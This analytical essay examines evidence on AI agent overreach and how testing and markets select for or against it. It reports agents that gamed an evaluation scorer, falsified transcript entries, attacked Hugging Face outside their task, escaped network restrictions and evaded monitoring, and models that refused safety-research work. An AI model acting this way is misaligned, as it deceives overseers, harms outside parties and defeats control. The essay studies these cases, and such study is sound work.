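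A model can recognise a test without being an agent, just as it can recognise a sonnet. But a scheming model would need this ability, and its growth during training shows that an ability useful for concealment can increase before anyone knows whether the model has anything to conceal.

### What were the Hugging Face agents trying to do?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test of their hacking skills. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent software with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but they found a way to exchange messages.

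An early explanation, reported by Fortune (2026) in July, was that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for material that would help them pass. One of the company's employees said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had acted with some caution. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found a different and stranger motive.

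Some tasks were impossible because the software flaw turned out not to be exploitable. Agents with these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Within four hours of setting up a shared message board, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They hesitated to rely on this method because they thought the automatic scorer would read the records of their work and reject flags obtained by cheating, so they spent days trying to fool the scorer instead. As far as METR knows, OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, and the original cheat would have worked. About 1,200 of the agents used the board, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

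*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) gives the personal view of one of METR's investigators. A reader replied that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description. The reader thought the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that sending messages or hiding information had become useful for that.

This explains much of what happened, but the agents' task was to exploit a particular flaw, and many tried to get a passing score without doing that. They also joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assignment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. An agent that treats passing as the goal is closer to a fitness-seeker than to an agent that wants the work done as asked.

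Some agents also risked their own scores for the group. They set traps that would send information about the scorer to the message board after they had submitted their work. An agent's run would be over by then, so it could gain nothing from its trap, and a fault in the trap might make the agent fail. An agent that cared only about its own score would have refused to take that risk. Cotra was surprised that agents made such sacrifices and that they pressed each other to do so.

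The cooperation also has less surprising explanations. An agent with an impossible task expected to fail, so it had little to lose. Copies of the same model might also treat each other's success as their own, as Hendrycks predicted when he applied Hamilton's rule to AI. The cooperation also had limits. According to METR, the agent that first proposed the traps deleted its own minutes before submitting its work, because it thought the risk to its score outweighed the likely benefit.

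The test was badly set up. It included impossible tasks, and OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that the guardrails on the company's commercial products would have identified the attack as unsafe. These faults gave the agents a motive and an opportunity to cheat, but they don't explain why so many agents carried on after noticing that they had gone beyond their assignment.

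Selection may help explain this behaviour. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report, the company traced the behaviour to its research environment more than two months before the break-in. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May. If sharing cheats on those boards led to higher scores, training would have strengthened the habit. Whether it did is the most important open question about the incident, and METR's investigation, which concentrated on 7 to 13 July, couldn't answer it. OpenAI could investigate by giving the same test to versions of the model saved before and after May.

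The main model was an internal one that OpenAI calls "highly persistent". GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity. That could be because Sol was less likely to join, or because OpenAI ran fewer copies of it.

The incident is the strongest evidence of broad agency so far, but it is incomplete. The agents pursued a shared project that outlasted individual runs, worked on other agents' tasks as well as their own, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. More than 7% of the transcripts in METR's dataset contained falsified entries, although all those investigators saw were small, easily noticed trials. The agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. They also focused on a single evaluation. To establish broad agency more firmly, investigators would need to know whether the agents kept cheating in unrelated work or after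 a person had told them to stop.

METR's account also has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says it noted any important removals in the text.

### Attacks outside the assigned target

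The UK's AI Security Institute has found similar overreach in tests of single models. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In such an attack, an intruder tampers with software that the real target depends on. Here, that software was outside the limits of the task. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking requests.

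The figures count completed attacks, which depend on skill as well as willingness, so they don't show that the newer model is almost five times as willing to break rules. For example, if both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and Astra succeeded in 97% of those attempts and Sol in 21%, they would complete attacks in about 29% and 6% of runs. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of selection, because the two models differ in much more than one training score.

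Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a finding from OpenAI's system card, the document released with the model. In independent evaluations, Astra sometimes asked for permission and then went ahead without receiving it. Asking suggests that the model had recognised a limit, which makes it less likely that it misunderstood the task. Going ahead without an answer would be weaker evidence of resistance to correction than defying a refusal.

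The institute had also seen models act against real targets. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 during an evaluation, none of which is known to have caused harm. In one case, an agent tried to insert a malicious change into a software project, and a second agent pretended to have reviewed the code. The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks entirely unsurprising because the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the cyber classifiers.

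Willison is right that these conditions made attacks more likely, and a count of 19 is weak evidence of how often they would occur in ordinary use. But internet access alone doesn't explain why an agent would attack strangers. SecurityBrief UK reports the institute's explanation that the agent had persistently pursued its assigned objective. On that explanation, both sets of tests show bounded agency that ignored limits. The agents used forbidden means to pursue goals that people had given them, and these results don't show them pursuing a different goal afterwards.

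### Are the models playing a role?

Boudry attributes apparent deception to imitation and compares it to a chatbot declaring undying love. He quotes the computer scientist Jerry Kaplan, who expects even a superintelligent AI to do nothing but wait for input. The evidence so far is consistent with part of this view, because the shutdown tests, the Hugging Face incident and the UK tests all began with a task that people had set.

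Imitation also accounts well for the style of the Hugging Face agents' behaviour. They wrote about owners, deadlines and vetoes, much as a team of programmers might, and one agent responded to the discovery of the message board with "OH MY GOD!" But teams of programmers in the training data also follow rules and report problems to their managers, so imitation alone doesn't explain why the agents copied some human behaviour and not the rest. The impossible tasks and whatever their earlier training had rewarded seem more likely explanations.

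An action can also be harmful whether or not a desire caused it. The intrusion at Hugging Face was real, and an agent that played a power-seeker in every job, with real access to computers, would have broad agency. Boudry's objection that AI systems have no lasting self applies fairly well to the Hugging Face agents. Each ran for a limited time, but new agents took over work from earlier ones through the message board. A group of temporary agents can therefore pursue a project for days even if none of them has a lasting self.

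Some of the best evidence for imitation comes from an attempt to reduce misbehaviour. Chin reports that after Anthropic trained Claude on examples of AI safety principles and fictional stories about well-behaved AI, the blackmail rate in its test fell from 65% to 19%. If stories can make a model behave better, other stories may have contributed to its bad behaviour. This doesn't prove that they did, because the training could have worked even if the bad behaviour had another cause.

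### Results that point the other way

More recent Claude models never or almost never resort to blackmail in the original blackmail test. This gives some support to Drexler and Boudry, who expect developers to notice and remove unwanted behaviour, though part of the improvement might come from models recognising a well-known test. Anthropic's researchers also reported four other problems in high-risk simulations, including models secretly tampering with code and altering transcripts in ways that would bias later decisions.

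The UK institute has also had reassuring results. According to Nexairi, it tested four frontier models as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. The models couldn't reliably tell the scenarios from real use, which makes the result more convincing than one from an obvious test. However, Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to work on the safety research, which left fewer cases where they could have sabotaged it.

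These findings are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the by-product argument, in which competence reliably makes systems hostile to human control. They fit better with a weaker version, in which training produces persistent agents whose adherence to limits varies with the model and the situation. Good behaviour in one kind of test may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour in another. Newer Claude models had almost stopped attempting blackmail in Anthropic's simulated office, but Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, carried out most of the unsanctioned actions in the UK institute's evaluation on the open internet.

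## Can developers and buyers select against unwanted agency?

AI models differ in how well they keep to the limits of a task, so developers and buyers can select the ones that do this best. If they did so consistently, broad agency could become rarer even as agents became more capable. How well this works depends on how much of an agent's behaviour people can see and how much of the damage falls on the developers and buyers themselves.

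### Overreach as a commercial problem

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that companies have commercial reasons to keep AI under control, because unreliable systems lose them customers and expose them to legal claims.

Suppose an agent saves a firm $50 on each task, but once in 1,000 tasks it oversteps and does $100,000 of damage to the firm's own systems. The damage averages $100 per task, so the firm loses an average of $50 per task by using the agent. If a rival developer sells an otherwise identical agent that oversteps once in 10,000 tasks, the average damage falls to $10 and the firm gains $40 per task. The firm would therefore have a financial reason to choose the second agent, even if neither it nor the developers cared about AI safety.

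Boudry sees the same pressure coming from companies, consumers and regulators, who all want obedient, helpful systems, even to the point of annoying caution. He draws on Will Rinehart's argument that the race to release new models also gives companies a strong reason to build better tools for aligning them. This is especially plausible for agents, because a company can't sell an agent for unattended work if customers have to watch it.

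The argument works best for failures that customers notice and can trace to the agent. It also assumes that customers can compare failure rates. If the first agent fails once in 1,000 tasks, a firm that uses it for 500 tasks has a 61% chance of seeing no failures, so the firm may not learn that it bought the worse product until a failure has caused harm. Developers can run far more than 500 trials before release.

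### What became of GPT-6.1 Astra?

Developers can select against unwanted agency by declining to release a model, as OpenAI did in September 2026. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October, but said on 28 September that it would not. Internal tests had found that the model sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and didn't always report accurately what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

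Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less prone than its predecessor to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it remained difficult to build an agent that pushes through obstacles but stays within its permitted scope. Persistence and overreach increased together, as the by-product argument predicts, but one model isn't enough evidence that training for persistence caused the overreach.

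The decision is good evidence that a developer can reject a more capable model because of how it behaves. But a rejected version can still lead to successors. OpenAI kept the underlying model and planned to keep refining it. Seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes as a new version of the company's most advanced model.

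OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, the newer model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests was better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them, but this is a reasonable suspicion rather than a measured result.

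GPT-6 Astra was an imperfect standard. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in the UK institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra sometimes kept attacking after testers had told it that anything not listed was out of scope. In some runs it reasoned that an action was outside the limits but took it anyway because the action was harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it. OpenAI therefore seems to have been firmer about rejecting a model worse than the one on sale than about requiring the replacement to be better.

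Leaving obstacles out of its reports could even help a model sell, just as falsely reporting that work is finished could get an assistant's contract renewed.

Buyers also change the balance between persistence and caution after release. OpenAI warns in its developer guide that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation if the user's intent is unclear. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes the instructions OpenAI suggests for customers who want fewer pauses. They tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working. It should still stop if the scope changes substantially, it is blocked, or the user has to make a decision, and check before doing anything irreversible. These limits are sensible, but a customer who finds the pauses irritating can leave them out.

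### Did the September pause change the models?

OpenAI paused training for a different reason. On 20 September, an internal research model (not GPT-6.1 Astra) that was supposed to work offline got round a restriction on network access and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

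The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October after an 11-day pause. Before resuming, OpenAI sent teams of agents to look for ways out of its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company barred internet access for the training.

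These measures mostly restrict what a model can reach, but they may also affect selection. An agent that can't contact an outside chatbot can't raise its score by asking it for help, so training can't strengthen that habit. The measures do little about habits that earlier training strengthened. Outsiders also have limited means of checking the fixes. In October, METR and Redwood Research said they had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

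### Harm to outsiders and pressure from rivals

The victims of overreach are often not the developer's customers. Hugging Face, for example, wasn't buying anything from OpenAI when agents broke into its systems during a test. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. Non-customers can't punish a developer by taking their business elsewhere, so they depend on the courts, regulators or the developer's concern for its reputation.

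In simplified form, a buyer gains from using an agent if

saving > buyer's own losses + (share of outsiders' losses that the buyer has to pay × outsiders' losses)

Suppose the agent that saves $50 per task causes average losses of $10 to the buyer and $200 to other people. Society loses $160 per task, but a buyer who has to pay only a tenth of the outsiders' losses still gains $20. Using the agent becomes unprofitable only when the buyer's share exceeds a fifth. Liability law can therefore give buyers a financial reason to reject agents that harm outsiders, provided that the outsiders can discover the harm and prove which agent caused it.

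One company's restraint may also help its competitors. Bloomberg describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing intensely for business customers. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic was due to list its shares, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

Suppose five companies each develop a model with GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, and each has an 80% chance of deciding to shelve it. If they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which leaves about a 67% chance that at least one releases its model. Customers who value the model's persistence and don't notice its overreach could then buy it. The chance of a release is lower if companies influence each other or face the same regulator, and higher if each fears that its rivals will release first.

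### When testing favours concealment

Müller and colleagues compare imperfect control of evolving AI to antibiotics, which promote resistance by killing the bacteria that lack it. In a passage Boudry quotes, they warn that control that is not completely effective will select for the ability to evade it. Boudry agrees that this would happen if AI went feral. Something similar can happen in ordinary testing, even though developers control all the copying.

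Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 candidate systems. Of these, 900 stay within scope, 90 overreach openly, and 10 overreach covertly, meaning they mostly avoid it during tests. Each round, a test rejects 5% of the in-scope systems, 90% of the open overreachers, and only 10% of the covert ones. The developer then copies the survivors until there are 1,000 systems again.

| Rounds of testing | In scope | Open overreachers | Covert overreachers | All overreachers | Covert share of overreachers |
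|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 97.9% | 1.03% | 1.03% | 2.06% | 50% |
| 2 | 98.9% | 0.11% | 0.99% | 1.10% | 90% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.01% | 0.94% | 0.95% | 99% |

Testing makes this population much safer by cutting the share of overreachers from 10% to about 0.95%, and it removes nearly all the open ones. But covert overreachers make up about 99% of those that remain, and their share of the whole population has hardly changed. At this rate, it would take about 43 rounds to reduce the odds of covert overreach tenfold.

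The test results also become misleading. In a fourth round, the test would correctly identify only about one system in 1,000 as an overreacher, although nearly one in 100 would overreach in use. A developer who judged safety by the falling number of detections would underestimate the rate of overreach by a factor of nine.

A better test that caught half of the covert overreachers in each round would reduce their share to about 0.16% after three rounds. A test that caught only 2% of them would make covert overreach more common, because it would wrongly reject a larger share of harmless systems (5%).

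Real testing could be less effective than this example for two reasons. First, the calculation assumes that every round gives the developer an independent chance of catching each covert system. If the rounds all use similar tests, a system that passes the first will probably pass the others. Second, developers often retrain a system that fails instead of discarding it. The first round catches 81 open overreachers. If retraining taught 5% of them to hide the behaviour, it would add about four covert systems to the nine that had already passed.

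Concealment doesn't require intelligence. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) describes an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria with digital organisms, self-copying programs like those in Tierra. Ofria wanted to prevent them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his software paused the simulation, measured the mutant's replication speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

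Replication rates levelled off, then began to rise again. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. He replaced these with random inputs like those in the main environment. The organisms then evolved to perform only some of the time the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could still replicate faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates in the main environment and removing any organism about to replicate faster than its ancestors.

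Lo and Zhao cite a similar finding by Baker and colleagues (2025). When training strongly penalised signs of misbehaviour in language models' written reasoning, the models kept misbehaving but learned to hide it.

Ofria's solution suggests that developers should monitor agents in real use as well as test them beforehand. Unlike developers, though, he could measure the trait he cared about exactly. An organism that replicated too fast also did no damage before he removed it, whereas a company that discovers covert overreach only in its customers' systems has already allowed some harm.

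### When does helping people pay?

People can remove unwanted systems through testing and give the systems they prefer more money, computing power and help. In November 2026, Lo and Zhao published a mathematical model of when this is enough. It concerns lineages of AI systems, such as the running copies of one model family. Each copy can either provide a service to people, which uses some of its resources, or put everything into making more copies. Lo and Zhao call the first behaviour aligned and the second self-directed. They don't assume that any system plans its own reproduction.

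Copies of the same model share weights, hardware and suppliers, so one failure can affect them all. If people mainly restore the copies that have helped them, aligned lineages are more likely to recover from such a failure. This could outweigh the advantage that self-directed lineages get from not spending resources on helping people.

Suppose that in normal times, which make up 80% of generations, an aligned copy leaves 1.5 copies and a self-directed one leaves 2. In the other 20%, a shared failure occurs. An aligned copy then leaves 1 copy, and a self-directed one leaves 0.1. Self-directed copies do better on average, with 1.62 copies per generation compared with 1.4. Over four normal generations and one failure, however, the results multiply:

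- A fully self-directed lineage grows by a factor of 2⁴ × 0.1 = 1.6.
- A fully aligned lineage grows by a factor of 1.5⁴ × 1 ≈ 5.1.

Selection over many generations therefore favours the behaviour with the best compound growth. If *f* is the share of aligned behaviour in a lineage, and *x*ₐ and *x*ᵦ are the numbers of copies that aligned and self-directed instances leave, the favoured *f* maximises

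E[log(*f* × *x*ₐ + (1 − *f*) × *x*ᵦ)]

The E means an average over normal times and failures. With the numbers above, this is

0.8 × log(2 − 0.5*f*) + 0.2 × log(0.1 + 0.9*f*)

Its highest point is at *f* ≈ 0.71. A lineage with that mixture grows by a factor of about 5.4 over the same five generations, slightly more than a fully aligned one. It gains from some self-directed behaviour in normal times and still has enough aligned copies to survive a failure.

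The result depends on self-directed copies recovering badly from failure. If they left 0.8 copies after a failure instead of 0.1, a fully self-directed lineage would grow by a factor of 12.8, and selection would favour *f* = 0, meaning no aligned behaviour. In this example, the favoured *f* already reaches 0 when they leave 0.5 copies.

### Thresholds for targeting and autonomy

Self-directed copies might recover well because people restore them by mistake, or because they can restore themselves. Lo and Zhao derive a threshold for each. Suppose people offer help only after failures, and let

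- *p* be the chance of a shared failure in each generation,
- *c* be the fraction of a copy's resources that aligned behaviour uses up,
- *s* be people's targeting accuracy, so that they restore an aligned copy with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, and
- *q* be the lineage's capacity to restore itself, as a fraction of the human capacity to restore it.

The favoured share of aligned behaviour is then

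*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *q*)/(2*s* − 1)

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second grows when people restore the wrong copies or when the lineage needs less help. Selection favours some aligned behaviour only if

*s* > ((1 − *p*)*c*(1 + *q*) + *p*) / ((1 − *p*)*c* + 2*p*)

which is the same as requiring

*q* < (2*s* − 1)*p*/((1 − *p*)*c*) − (1 − *s*)

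In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, failures happen in 2% of generations and aligned behaviour uses 10% of resources. People then need a targeting accuracy above about 86% to sustain any aligned behaviour, even if a lineage can't restore itself at all. With perfect accuracy, aligned behaviour still disappears once the lineage's capacity to restore itself reaches about 20% of people's capacity to restore it. At 95% accuracy, the limit drops to about 13%. Even in the best case, with perfect targeting and complete dependence on people, selection favours aligned behaviour only 20% of the time, which Lo and Zhao show can be too little to prevent the human population from declining.

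Both conditions could weaken with time. A lineage might use its resources to improve its own ability to recover. If protecting itself this way takes fewer resources than helping people does, selection abruptly switches from favoring help to favoring self-recovery. The AI population could also grow while the amount of human help stays fixed, leaving less help for each AI.

Targeting has a free-rider problem, because checking which systems deserve help takes effort and everyone benefits from the result. If people who don't check get the same benefit, selection among people favours not checking. Similarly, when a company audits its AI supplier, its rivals can use the better products without paying for audits. Companies can share the cost through an industry body or a regulator, which is one of the institutional responses missing from Lo and Zhao's model.

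The market-discipline argument relies on rewards in normal times. Suppose people give the copies they favour an extra reward *B*, measured as a fraction of a copy's normal output. Selection favours full alignment if

(2*s* − 1) × *B* ≥ *c*

If aligned behaviour means giving up 10% of resources and people identify it correctly 80% of the time, a reward of about 17% is enough to offset the loss. At 55% accuracy, they would need to offer 100%. Better information about how systems behave can therefore substitute for a much larger reward.

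### How severe should penalties be?

People can also withhold computing power from systems they judge to be self-directed, or restrict their release. Lo and Zhao represent this as a penalty, the fraction of copies that such a system loses. They compare four kinds of system: one that is openly self-directed, one that really complies, one that gives something up to look aligned while remaining self-directed, and one that gives something up to copy itself outside human control.

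In their example, real compliance costs 10% of a system's copies, looking aligned costs 15% and escaping costs 20%. People misjudge self-directed and compliant systems 10% of the time, and the other two avoid penalties altogether. The growth of each kind, relative to an unpenalised self-directed system, is:

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Looks aligned | Escapes | Favoured kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
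| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Looks aligned |

Selection favours real compliance only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A smaller penalty isn't worth avoiding. People sometimes penalise compliant systems by mistake, and a larger penalty makes those mistakes harm compliant systems more, so systems that only look aligned do better.

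The upper limit results as much from errors in testing as from the severity of the penalty. Under Lo and Zhao's formula, halving the error rate to 5% removes the limit, and compliance then wins at any penalty above about 11%. Easier concealment has the opposite effect. If the burden of looking aligned were only 11%, no penalty would favour real compliance. This is a reason for developers to reduce false alarms and make concealment harder before they increase the penalties for failing a test.

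The benefits of control may not last if it ends. If aligned behaviour then uses 5% of resources and brings no reward, and failures are rare, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems falls to about 8% of its starting value after 50 AI generations, which Lo and Zhao treat as roughly one human generation. This estimate assumes uncontrolled selection, so it isn't a forecast for commercial models while companies still decide which ones to copy.

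### Is alignment costly to an AI?

These results depend most on the assumption that helping people reduces an AI system's immediate reproduction. That is reasonable for agents competing for computing power without supervision, but in a market, the revenue from helping people usually pays for a product's computing power. If customers preferred agents that stay within the scope of their tasks and could recognise them, aligned behaviour would not reduce reproduction overall, and selection would favour it even if nothing ever failed.

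Jain described a trade-off in GPT-6.1 Astra between finishing tasks and staying within limits, which suggests that selecting against unwanted agency sometimes makes a system less useful. The loss probably varies between jobs. An agent that edits documents can stop and ask with little delay, while one that repairs servers overnight may lose hours waiting for an answer. Developers could estimate the loss by training two versions of a model, one with extra training on staying in scope, and comparing how much useful work each completes and how much customers will pay for each.

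Lo and Zhao define alignment by what a system does and how that affects its reproduction, so a self-directed system in their model need not have broad agency. A product that spread by being addictive might count as self-directed without having any goals. They also assume that copies in a lineage act independently. If all the copies acted together, a mixture of aligned and self-directed copies would offer no protection, and selection would usually favour complete alignment or none. Lo and Zhao say the quantities in their formulas are hard to estimate, and they present the thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts.
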